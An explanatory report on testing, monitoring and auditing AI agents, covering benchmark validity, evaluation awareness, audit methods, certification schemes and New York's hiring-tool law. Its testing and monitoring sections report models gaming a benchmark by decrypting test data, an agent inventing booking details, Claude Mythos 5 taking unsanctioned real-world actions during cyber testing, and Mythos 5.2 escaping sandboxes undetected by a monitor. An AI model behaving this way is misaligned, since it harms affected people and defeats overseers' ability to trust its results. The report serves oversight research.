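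A refund benchmark would lack task validity if the correct response to 40 of its 100 requests were to pay nothing, because an agent that does nothing would score 40% even though it can't judge refunds. If the scoring software only searched the agent's reply for the word "refunded", the benchmark would lack outcome validity, because an agent that falsely claimed to have paid would pass.

Agents can also look for shortcuts themselves. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to find the answers to a web-browsing benchmark online and decrypt the test data instead of solving the problems.

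Koch and Wellbrock cite the 2025 work's finding that these flaws can make a benchmark misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time could therefore appear to succeed 80% of the time and pass a gate set at 75%.

The 2025 work turned its two conditions into a checklist, and the designers of some later benchmarks report how well their benchmarks meet it. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. A pilot study had exposed shortcuts, so the designers kept the test data out of the agent's reach and had a separate agent calculate the score. Another agent checks each run for attempts to game the evaluation, and the designers had compared its judgements with those of people. The benchmark still lacks results from human researchers for comparison. Such precautions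 make a score harder to inflate, but they do not make the tasks more like the work a particular deployer has in mind.

Construct validity is a broader problem, because a score can be accurate without measuring what the deployer cares about. In Singapore's runs of the six Korean tasks, one model that Baek and colleagues tested met 86.9% of the safety criteria, but only 46.4% of its runs met all of them. If a single leak can harm a customer, the lower figure is closer to what a deployer means by "safe".

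An agent can also appear safe because it is incompetent. In one run, an agent that was supposed to summarise software issues and remove sensitive data read only their titles. The model that scored the run counted this as safe handling, but a human reviewer objected that the agent had never faced the risk. Baek and colleagues therefore excluded safety criteria that an agent never reached and reported their share separately, which was as high as 19.1% for one model. Without that figure, a deployer might mistake an agent's incompetence for safety and give it more authority.

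### When a model suspects a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines this when it tests advanced models before release, and published its recent findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

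A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. In an Anthropic measure that comes closer to behaviour, an investigator uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for test awareness means that the awareness is connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts reached that level, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The post objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

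Suspecting a test can make an agent behave worse as well as better. In the flight-booking task, one agent could not open the booking site, decided that it was in a test environment and invented the reservation details. A much more serious case occurred during AISI's own testing in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

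AISI then recreated the test in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. This is sensible because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage.

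Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test. The difference matters to a deployer because better training should carry over to real work, but good behaviour that depends on recognising a test may not. In an earlier case, the evaluator Apollo Research found so much test awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*.

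#### What this does to a pass mark

Suppose the retailer sets a pass mark of 99.5%, and its refund agent handles all 1,000 test requests correctly. By the earlier rule for clean samples, the retailer can be 95% confident that the failure rate under test conditions is below 0.3%. But if the agent suspected a test in 96% of those cases, and behaves differently when it doesn't suspect one, only 40 results show how it behaves without suspicion. Forty clean results can't rule out a failure rate as high as 7%, which would mean about 1,400 mistakes on 20,000 refunds a month, compared with 60 at 0.3%.

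The retailer could bring the limit back down to 0.3% by running more tests of the same kind, but it would need 25,000 clean tests, because only one in 25 would show how the agent behaves when it doesn't suspect it is being tested.

This is a pessimistic case. The 96% figure comes from one test of one model, and a routine refund may arouse much less suspicion. An agent may also suspect that live work is a test, and would then behave more as it does in tests. If suspicion made no difference, all 1,000 results would count. But the pass rate is 100% in all these situations, so the retailer can't tell from it which one applies.

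A safety margin can partly solve this problem. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to include margins for the limitations of their risk assessments. Raising the pass mark would not help the retailer, because its agent already has a perfect score. Instead, the retailer would have to give the agent less authority than the score alone seems to justify, for example by keeping the limit at $200 rather than raising it to $500.

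### How far better testing helps

One reply to these doubts is to make tests more realistic. Baek and colleagues used the same kinds of tool connections as real deployments, left irrelevant files and records in place, and disguised signs that the systems were local copies. Agents rarely said they were in a simulation, and only in one of the 12 tasks. This is encouraging, but it doesn't count unstated suspicions, and newer models may recognize simulations more easily.

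Realistic tests also carry more risk. AISI deliberately allowed internet access in the test that went wrong, as was its standard practice at the time, but it has since stopped doing so. IMDA advises organisations to weigh realism against the danger of giving an untested agent tools that affect the real world. The retailer could fairly safely replay last month's refund requests with the payment system disconnected. The agent would see genuine requests, but the replay couldn't show how customers would have responded to its questions.

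Repeated runs help testers account for ordinary variation in results, especially if they also change the wording. Knovel found that City Developments' system sometimes answered "unknown" to a reworded question even though the figure existed. But repetition does not correct a bias present in every run. If an agent recognises the test each time, every run will give the same misleading result.

A result should also be taken to apply only to the exact configuration that produced it. The two institutes gave the same tasks to the same models, but each built its own test software. On the six Singapore tasks, one model was fully correct and fully safe in 58.3% of runs with Singapore's software and 35.0% with South Korea's. Each figure comes from 60 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A supplier's score for its own version of an agent may therefore be a poor guide to how the agent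 will perform with a deployer's tools and instructions. Deployers should repeat the full set of tests after every significant change, including a fix, because City Developments' fix for one fault caused another.

Gradual rollout provides evidence from real work while limiting how many people a failure can affect. But the early stages are usually the easiest, so a first phase as restricted as GovTech's would be weak evidence of how an agent with more tools would behave when contractors use it.

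#### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can catch failures that tests missed, and IMDA recommends monitoring an agent's conversations, tool calls and reasoning separately. However, AISI's December findings suggest that monitoring is becoming less reliable too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

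One of these properties is that models write out their reasoning. Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about 6 minutes. If an agent can do more of its work without writing it down, a monitor that reads its reasoning has less to examine. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

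AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

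AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that is hard to hide or that needs long reasoning. The refund agent is relatively easy to monitor because the payment system logs every payment. An agent that can run any command on a computer has many more ways to do something harmful that looks harmless.

### What would settle the question

It would help to know how much an agent's behavior changes when it suspects a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research and whether they could distinguish evaluations from real deployment. Deployers could connect these two questions with an experiment on ordinary work. They would give an agent the same tasks in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test, such as placeholder names, and one without. They could then hide some of the same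 tasks among its live requests, with safeguards to stop any harmful action from taking effect. If the failure rates were similar in all three settings, suspicion would matter little for that agent and that type of work.

Published comparisons of test results with incident rates in use would be the more important evidence. To produce them, many deployers of similar agents would record each agent's exact configuration, its score and their definition of a failure before release. For six months after release, someone outside each team would apply the same definition to a random sample of the agent's live actions, because the number of reported incidents depends on how well a deployer monitors. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% failure rate in tests from a 2% rate in use, each deployer would need to check about 2,300 actions in each setting. At five minutes per check, the live sample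 would take about 190 hours.

If agents that failed 1% of their tests also failed about 1% of the time in use, deployers could reasonably use test scores to decide when to give an agent more authority. If agents consistently failed three times as often in use as in tests, the scores would still be useful after an adjustment. If agents with better scores were no safer in use, a failed test would still be a reason to hold an agent back, but a pass would not be a reason to give it more authority.

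## How agents are audited and what an audit can establish

Override rates, test scores and incident counts usually come from the deployer or its supplier, and both have an interest in good results. In an audit, someone who did not do the work checks evidence about it against stated criteria. This can give customers, regulators and the deployer's board more reason to believe the figures. How much more depends on what the auditor examined, how definite the criteria were, and who chose and paid the auditor.

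### Three objects of audit

People use the word "audit" for examinations of quite different things:

| What the auditor examines | Typical question | Example | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organisation's management system | Does the company have working procedures for assigning responsibility, assessing AI risks and correcting problems? | Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 | How any particular agent behaves |
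| One deployed agent | Did this agent, with these tools and permissions, stay within its approved limits? | An audit of an online retailer's refund agent | How the agent will behave after its next update |
| The developer of a frontier model | Does the company manage the risks of the models it trains and releases? | The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 | Whether a customer has set up the model safely |

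Buyers can easily mistake one kind of audit for another. A supplier might show a customer the certificate for the supplier's management system, when the customer needs to know whether the agent connected to its payroll can change salaries. In its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) warns banks that suppliers' certificates and model tests are useful background but don't establish that a bank has properly configured and controlled its own agent. AIUC sells certification, so it had little reason to understate what a certificate proves.

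### How independent the auditor is

Internal review is the least independent kind of check because internal auditors work for the company whose agent they are examining. However, they can see almost everything and can soon check again. For high-risk uses in finance, AIUC recommends that the agent's owner first demonstrate its controls, that a separate risk team then challenge the evidence, and that internal auditors finally assess whether the controls work.

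Outside auditors don't work for the company they examine, though it usually chooses and pays them. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires audits of automated hiring tools. Under the accompanying rule, auditors aren't independent if they helped to build, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The rule still lets the employer pick the auditor. Outside auditors may also see less than internal ones. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's underlying system and training data.

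Certification adds published criteria and a certificate for those who meet them. In some schemes, an accreditation body also checks the certifier. The audited party still pays the certifier, so certification is not automatically more independent than an ordinary outside audit.

Professional guidance for internal auditors is still mostly about AI in general. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, has an AI Auditing Framework, and in August IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) announced practical tools for applying it. The IIA's advice on agents is more preliminary. In June, in the webinar notice *Agentic AI* (2026), it told auditors that it was not too early to start thinking about agents, even if their plans for the year didn't include them. KPMG's *The Agentic Opportunity* (2026), a playbook written with the IIA's Singapore branch, urges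 internal audit to become a "strategic partner" in governing AI. That could involve auditors earlier, but auditors who help design a control should not later audit it.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives auditors more specific checks. Under its *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, auditors should confirm that companies offering AI applications have an independent audit at least every 12 months and after significant changes. The second condition matters more for agents, which change often. For organisations that buy AI, the Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* recommends checking that vendor contracts include audit requirements and that the organisation examines how its employees use AI tools.

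### Auditing one agent, step by step

An audit of the retailer's refund agent would start by setting the scope and criteria. The auditor records the model version, instructions, tools and permissions, and chooses a period to examine, such as October. The criteria come from the agent's written authorisation, including the rule that an employee must approve any refund above $200. If the retailer never wrote its rules down, the auditor reports the lack of criteria as the first finding.

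The scope of an audit is hard to fix if the agent's configuration keeps changing. Quessadda-Vial proposes approved baselines, which are versions of the whole configuration that nobody can edit afterwards, so that an auditor can compare what ran with what the company approved. The paper compares five platforms that companies use to manage and monitor agents, and none offered such a baseline as a built-in feature. Without one, the auditor may have to piece the configuration together from several systems.

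Next, the auditor confirms the retailer's register of agents. The register might list one agent that can pay refunds. The auditor should check this against every login the payment system accepted in October. Each login should belong to a named employee or a registered agent.

The auditor then compares the permissions the agent had with those the retailer approved. Access to employees' pay records would be an exception even if the agent never used it. The auditor also needs the history of changes, because an engineer could have granted extra access on 5 October and removed it on the 20th, and today's settings would not show it.

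After that comes the sampling of logged actions, where a common habit can mislead. In the earlier example, six of the agent's 1,500 refunds above $200 had no approval. If the auditor picks 60 of the 1,500 at random, the chance of missing all six is about:

*(1 − 60 ÷ 1,500)⁶ ≈ 78%*

The auditor would need to examine about 590 refunds to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six. But software can match all 1,500 refunds with the approval records in seconds. The auditor should use software to test every refund against rules this exact, and keep the manual sample for questions that need judgement, such as whether the customer's complaint justified a refund.

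All this depends on the logs being complete and unaltered. To test completeness, the auditor compares the agent's log with a record that neither the agent nor its operators can edit, such as the bank's. If the bank recorded 20,012 refunds and the log lists 20,000, the agent or someone using its login made 12 refunds that are missing from the log.

The auditor can use a tamper-evident log to test for alteration. Each entry contains a short code calculated from its own text and the previous entry's code, so changing or deleting an old entry makes the later codes wrong. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every code, so the retailer should send the latest code to an outsider each day. The auditor also can't use the codes to find a payment that was never logged, so the comparison with the bank is still necessary.

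For evidence, AIUC recommends records of what the agent received, which tools it called and their results, which permissions it used, who approved or overrode it, and what happened as a consequence. It advises against relying on the model's own written reasoning.

The auditor also repeats some of the retailer's tests on the agent as it now runs, and adds a few the retailer's staff haven't seen. If the agent fails a test it passed before release, the auditor has to find out whether the configuration changed, the agent's results vary from run to run, or the original report was wrong.

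The auditor also tests the stop button by asking the manager on duty, without warning, to stop the agent, and timing how long it takes until the last payment. The test should include a night shift, when the person who knows the procedure may be asleep. It should also check whether refunds already in the queue still go out, whether any other agents that this one started keep running, and whether the old login still works. At 20,000 refunds a month, a one-hour delay lets through about 28 more refunds on average, and probably far more during an attack.

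Finally, the auditor reports every exception, along with the evidence for it, its likely cause and the person responsible for fixing it. The auditor later checks the fix. AIUC wants the reports to identify the configuration and limits that the auditor assessed, the risks that remain, who accepted them, and which changes would require a new assessment. The retailer decides whether to keep using the agent, because an auditor who made that decision would be partly reviewing their own judgement in the next audit.

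A clean report would be good evidence that the approval control worked on this configuration in October, but not that the $200 limit is sensible or that employees read the requests before approving them.

Some rules suit this treatment much better than others. Koch and Wellbrock suggest asking four questions about any requirement: whether anyone can observe the event before or as it happens, whether the rule is precise enough for software to apply, whether there is time to intervene, and whether someone could reconstruct the evidence later. For the approval rule for large refunds, the answer to all four is yes. A rule that the agent must treat customers fairly is not precise enough for software to apply, so the auditor can offer only an opinion, and another competent auditor may disagree.

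### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, roles and procedures for managing AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit by an accredited body. The first stage reviews the management system's documents and design. The second evaluates whether the organisation's risk management, governance and controls work in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers' competence, consistency and impartiality (ISO, 2025).

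An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate requires more than a check of documents, and the certifiers are themselves accountable. But it certifies the organisation. The standard sets no limit on how often an agent may pay the wrong person, and Koch and Wellbrock note that ISO/IEC 42001 and similar texts don't specify where software should check an approval threshold, how it should block an unsafe tool call, or what evidence someone would need to replay a disputed action.

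The retailer could therefore hold a valid certificate in the same month that its agent paid six refunds without approval. A management system is supposed to notice and correct such failures, and an auditor might even count a prompt correction in the retailer's favour. The certificate does not mean that the agent never makes unapproved payments.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to provide insurance, audits and certification for agents. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

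A company that wants a certificate from AIUC chooses an auditor that AIUC has accredited, and the auditor examines evidence of the controls. Schellman was the first such auditor, and BSI offers the same service as its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the results. It repeats the tests every quarter.

The standard addresses an agent's conduct much more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. It calls for limits on which tools an agent can use, caps on transactions, logs of every tool call, and outside testing at least every three months to check whether the agent can take unauthorised actions. AIUC's consultation response gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The auditor would examine how the company configured the payment tool, the limits that apply and the records, while a tester would try to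 make the agent exceed its authority.

However, several controls that matter for oversight are optional in the release of 15 July 2026, including human approval for sensitive tool operations, logs that reveal tampering, and a way for users to pause or stop the agent. The refund agent could therefore qualify without the approval step that the retailer's policy depends on. A buyer has to find out which optional controls the certificate covers.

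AIUC discloses a commercial interest in the adoption of outside assurance. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser describes a broader conflict of interest in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. By contrast, the organisations that accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 are separate from the certifiers. Zeltser compares AIUC's position to that of credit rating agencies, whose fees came from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The standard also doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which products to submit and which tools and data to include.

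AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. Most certifiers lack this real incentive, but it applies only to insured losses that someone claims. If a certified agent wrongly refuses 500 refunds of $30 and the customers give up, the harm is $15,000 and AIUC may pay nothing. AIUC also collects its fees years before some of the losses occur. It could strengthen its case by publishing how often insured agents with and without each optional control led to claims, which would be better evidence about those controls than anything now available.

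### A required figure: New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied attempt to turn the principle that hiring tools should not discriminate into a figure that companies must publish. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city. The law predates most agents, but an agent that ranks applicants could fall under it.

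The figure is the impact ratio:

*impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group*

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and the tool selects 40 women and 60 men. The selection rates are 40% and 60%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

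US agencies have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, is a sign of possible discrimination. The women's ratio of 0.67 would fall below it. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the law requires no specific action in response to the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The department enforces the law but doesn't approve auditors.

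#### What the ratio can miss

The impact ratio measures whether a tool selects groups at similar rates, not whether it selects the right people. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1. For tools that score applicants, the ratio compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide differences among the top scorers. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The ratio is 1, even if the employer interviews only the top 20 and all of them are men.

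Missing data can also change an audit's result. In the worked example in New York City's rule, the tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. The example leaves out 250 people whose sex or race the employer didn't know. If as few as 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio would fall below 0.8.

Another problem is that ratios for small groups are unreliable. In the city's example, the only ratio below 0.8 belongs to Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. One more selection would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, such as this one. That avoids publishing figures that are mostly chance, but the audit may then contain nothing about the smallest groups.

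#### What happened when employers had to publish it

In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright and colleagues report that only 18 of the employers had published an audit, 13 had published a notice, and 11 had published both.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking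 the law or falls outside it.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors in a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Not publishing may be a sensible choice for the employer, because fines under the law could reach at most about $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.67 could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim.

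Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits in 44 reports. The city keeps no public collection, and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Many audits lacked demographic data for so many people that including them could have put the tools below the four-fifths threshold. Others used test data instead of data from real applicants, or combined data in ways that readers couldn't follow.

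Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

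The law was useful because it gave people outside the companies 116 audits to criticise, which they would not otherwise have had. But it specified only the formula. Employers decided whether the law applied to them, they and their auditors had wide discretion over the data, and a bad result had no consequences.

### Auditing frontier developers

Audits of the companies that develop the most advanced models are only beginning. Illinois passed the first US state law to require them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) explains that large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028.

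A federal commitment comes sooner but is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first audit contracts will have to allow for them later or rely on criteria that each company negotiates for itself.

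Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a defined scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

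These terms address the lack of access that hampered auditors of hiring tools. An evaluator who can read internal discussions and question staff may notice a problem that no published test would reveal. But embedded evaluators investigate and give their judgement without necessarily measuring the company against fixed criteria, so their work is not quite an audit. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners work for a public authority and the bank can't remove them, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

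The right to ask for a delay could also matter a great deal. If evaluators find a serious fault in a model and publish two months after its release, customers will have used the model for two months without knowing about the fault. As a simple safeguard, every report could state how long the company delayed it and how many passages the company removed.

METR works inside both companies, which may help it compare them, but a blind spot in its work could affect the assessment of two leading developers. AIUC warns of this risk in finance, where relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could produce what it calls "correlated false confidence".

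### Should independent audits be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory audits is that deployers with poor practices have little reason to volunteer, which is also the objection to Singapore's voluntary case studies. The people harmed, such as a customer whose refund the agent wrongly refused, can't demand an audit. The Comptroller's review also shows that a second check of the same documents can find much that the first missed.

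Opponents reply that an auditor without agreed criteria can only certify paperwork. If the law requires "appropriate human oversight" without defining it, the auditor will confirm that the company has a signed oversight policy. Such a certificate could do harm by giving people false reassurance, which critics of algorithm audits call "audit washing". Gerchick and colleagues note that early news reports described Local Law 144 as requiring companies to prove that their software was free of racial and gender bias, when it only required them to publish some ratios.

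New York's experience supports both sides. The law failed despite its exact formula, so agreeing on criteria is not enough. But most of its failures can be fixed. A legislature could define which systems need an audit regardless of how companies describe their own decisions, require companies to send every report to a public register, and specify what must happen after a bad result. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central register and a standard format.

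Some criteria for agents are already precise enough for compulsory audits. An auditor can establish whether every agent has an owner, whether its live permissions match the approved ones, whether its logs agree with the bank's, whether payments that needed approval had it, and whether the stop mechanism works. It makes sense to require audits of these first, at least for agents that can move money or change important records. Compulsory audits of fairness or the quality of human oversight would be premature, because auditors would mostly report on documents.

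Researchers could test whether auditors find serious faults by setting up copies of a working agent and planting one in each, such as an unapproved permission, deleted log entries or a stop button that leaves queued payments running. Some deployers would choose and pay their auditor as usual. For the others, a regulator would pick the auditor at random and pay from a common fund. The auditors would not know that the fault was deliberate. If auditors chosen by deployers found the fault half the time and those picked by the regulator found it 80% of the time, about 40 audits in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both groups missed most of the faults, the opponents would be right about current auditing, regardless of who pays.

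Finding faults matters only if it leads to fewer wrongful actions. A government that made audits compulsory could test this by introducing the requirement in stages and choosing by lottery which deployers go first. Outside checkers would examine random samples of agents' actions at all the deployers, because audited deployers would probably report more incidents as their record-keeping improved. If, after two years, the first group's agents took no fewer wrongful actions than those of deployers not yet audited, the audits would have cost money without protecting anyone, even if their reports were accurate.

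## Which principles still lack a sound measure?

An auditor can check exactly whether an agent's permissions match the approved ones, but the principles behind those permissions are much broader. The table below gives the best available indicator for each of eight common principles, meaning the one that is hardest to satisfy while ignoring the principle. These indicators are often not the cheapest.

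| Principle | Best available indicator | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Share of running agents whose named owner can stop them in an unannounced drill | Agents that nobody answers for, and owners without the power to act | Whether the owner would notice a problem and choose to act |
| Human control | Share of planted errors that reviewers reject | Whether reviewers notice known kinds of mistake | Kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant |
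| Security | Share of outside testers' attacks that get past the limits on the agent | Resistance to known attacks | New attacks |
| Transparency | Share of consequential actions that an outsider can reconstruct from records | What the agent did, and with whose permission | Why the model chose that action |
| Fairness | Selection rates and error rates for each group | Differences in how the agent treats groups | Which differences are justified; anything about very small groups |
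| Reliability | Share of tasks that the agent gets right on every repeated run | Whether the agent succeeds consistently | How bad the failures are; tasks unlike the tests |
| Preserving human skill | Employees' accuracy on cases they handle without the agent | Whether they could take over | Skills that the chosen cases don't require |
| Safety of several agents together | Rate of harmful results when testers run the whole group | Failures that arise between agents | Combinations that nobody tested, especially with other firms' agents |

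Reliability and security have the soundest measures, because testers can repeat a task or an attack and count the failures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, defined twelve metrics that describe an agent in more detail than a success rate does. One of them, outcome consistency, is the average over all tasks of

*(2p − 1)²*

where *p* is the share of repeated runs in which the agent succeeds at that task. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time. One always succeeds at half of the tasks and always fails at the others, so it scores 1. The other has an even chance at every task, so it scores 0. The first agent is much easier to manage, because its failures are predictable. In tests of 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, though the current generation of models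 came out after the study.

Even these metrics involve a judgement about severity. Rabanser and colleagues weight a minor violation at 0.25 and a serious one at 1, so an agent that does serious harm in 1% of tasks has the same safety score, 0.99, as one that does minor harm in 4%. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare catastrophes.

Accountability, transparency, human skill and the safety of several agents working together have the weakest measures. Human control can be measured if a deployer is willing to plant errors and see whether people catch them.

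### Accountability: owners without power

A deployer can easily count the agents that have a named owner. But an owner also needs the authority to stop the agent and enough knowledge to recognise when to do so, and a register of owners doesn't record either. *No One to Blame* (2026) uses the term nominal responsibility for cases where someone is responsible on paper but lacks the authority to intervene. For example, the head of customer service at the online retailer may own its refund agent, while only an outside IT supplier can revoke the agent's login. The paper also quotes an AI engineer who finds it difficult to point to any one person as accountable.

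An unannounced drill would reveal more about ownership than the register does. Suppose a company has 40 agents, each with a named owner, and an auditor asks every owner to describe what the agent may do and then to stop it. If 30 owners describe the permissions correctly but only 18 can stop the agent without asking someone else, ownership in practice is 45%, although the register shows 100%.

The drill still doesn't show whether owners would use their power. A manager whose bonus depends on fast refunds may hesitate to switch off an agent that issues them quickly. The auditor could look for cases where an owner asked to restrict an agent and find out what the company did. There will usually be too few cases to calculate a meaningful rate, so the auditor has to review each one.

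### Transparency: what the agent did and why

People want to know both what an agent did and why. Good records can answer the first question. Koch and Wellbrock propose a minimum set of evidence for every action that changes something outside the agent:

- the identity the agent acted under and the limits of its authority
- the rule that applied and the resulting decision
- the state of the relevant data just before the action
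- the exact action proposed, including amounts and recipients
- any approval, override or exception
- a reference to the result in the outside system, such as a payment number
- a link to the full log

The share of consequential actions with all seven items is a better indicator than the share of actions "logged".

None of the seven items explains why the model proposed the action, and the model's written reasoning is unreliable evidence of this. In one of IMDA's case studies, the business software company Workday has its recruitment agent give the data it considered, the main factors and any uncertainties with each recommendation. Recruiters can then question these explanations. However, if Workday measured the share of recommendations that came with an explanation, the result could be 100% even if every explanation were wrong.

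*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) calls agents' explanations of themselves a "post-hoc mirage" and urges policymakers to rely only on records that the surrounding infrastructure captures at the time. It argues that firms undermine the EU AI Act's transparency requirements if they use such explanations to comply. The advice to rely on records is right for establishing what happened, but a customer whose refund an agent refused also wants to know why. The records may show only that the agent read the order, the policy and the customer's email before refusing.

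A deployer can test an explanation by checking whether it predicts what the agent does in a slightly different case. Suppose the refund agent writes that it refused a request because the customer waited 35 days and the policy allows 30. A tester changes only the wait, to 20 days, and runs the request several times. If the agent still refuses, its explanation was wrong or incomplete. The share of explanations that pass this test would be a real measure of transparency, but it would take many runs to collect, and no framework covered here calls for it.

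### Human skill: a warning without a measure

IMDA asks organisations to preserve employees' core skills but doesn't suggest how to tell whether employees are losing them. Evidence of such losses is still limited. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses the best-known case, a 2025 study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors' detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in procedures *without* AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

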